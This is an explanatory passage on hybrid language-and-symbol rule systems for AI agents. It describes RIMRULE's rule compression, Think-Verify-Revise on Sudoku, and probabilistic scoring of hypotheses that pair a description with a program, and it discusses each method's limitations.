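Several systems now store each rule in both forms. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collects rules from the mistakes of a language-model agent that uses software tools. A language model compares a failed attempt with a correct one and writes an if–then sentence. For example, if a question involves a distant family relationship, the agent should look up each relative in turn.

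A language model then translates every sentence into five fields: the domain, the context, the action, the strength of the advice and the type of tool. Each field accepts only values from a fixed list, so differently worded versions of one rule can become identical entries. A program then searches for the set of rules that minimises:

α × (total length of the rules in symbols) + (cost of the failures the rules do not explain)

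The number α sets how heavily length counts. The program drops a rule, or widens a rule about one tool to cover a whole type of tool, whenever the change lowers the total. On one benchmark, this reduced 151 rules to 121 and raised the agent's accuracy from 54.8 to 56.6 percent, compared with 50.1 percent without rules. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the part of the total that measures failures is also low for a set of rules that corrects no failures at all, so the method depends on starting from rules that work well.

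The agent receives the relevant rules as sentences. Gao and colleagues argue that executing the symbols directly would be brittle because real requests are too varied, but they did not test this claim. Their symbols help sort and find rules, while a language model interprets each rule in a particular case.

Other hybrids do execute the symbols. In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), a vision-language model reads a few labelled images of Sudoku grids and proposes rules written in logic. A trainable logic network tests the rules, and the results guide the next proposal. The system recovered the correct constraints with three kinds of handwritten characters. Sudoku's rules are well known, though, so the model may have recalled them from training instead of inferring them from the images.

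In Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, each hypothesis consists of a description in words and a Python program. A language model proposes the hypotheses, and the system weighs each one, *h*, against the examples e₁ to e_T:

p(h | e₁, …, e_T) ∝ p(h) × p(e₁ | h) × … × p(e_T | h)

The first factor is higher for short descriptions, and the others are higher when the program's output matches the example. Suppose the task is to guess a category of numbers, and the examples so far are 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39. "Multiples of 3" becomes a divisibility test that fails only on 31. "Numbers around 30" has to become a definite range. If the language model chooses 25 to 35, the program fails on four of the seven examples.

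The researchers compared their system with people who learned 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. With only five proposals at a time, the system predicted which rules people would find hard better than an older method that searched up to 500,000 programs. But the formula does not check that a description and its program agree, because the examples test only the program. If someone takes "numbers around 30" to include 36, the evidence for the program does not support that reading.

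The combination also has to rely on language for some tasks. Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a shopping assistant that asks customers questions to work out which product they want. A Python program can't generally compute whether a shampoo fits an answer about someone's hair, so the assistant uses a language model to judge each match.
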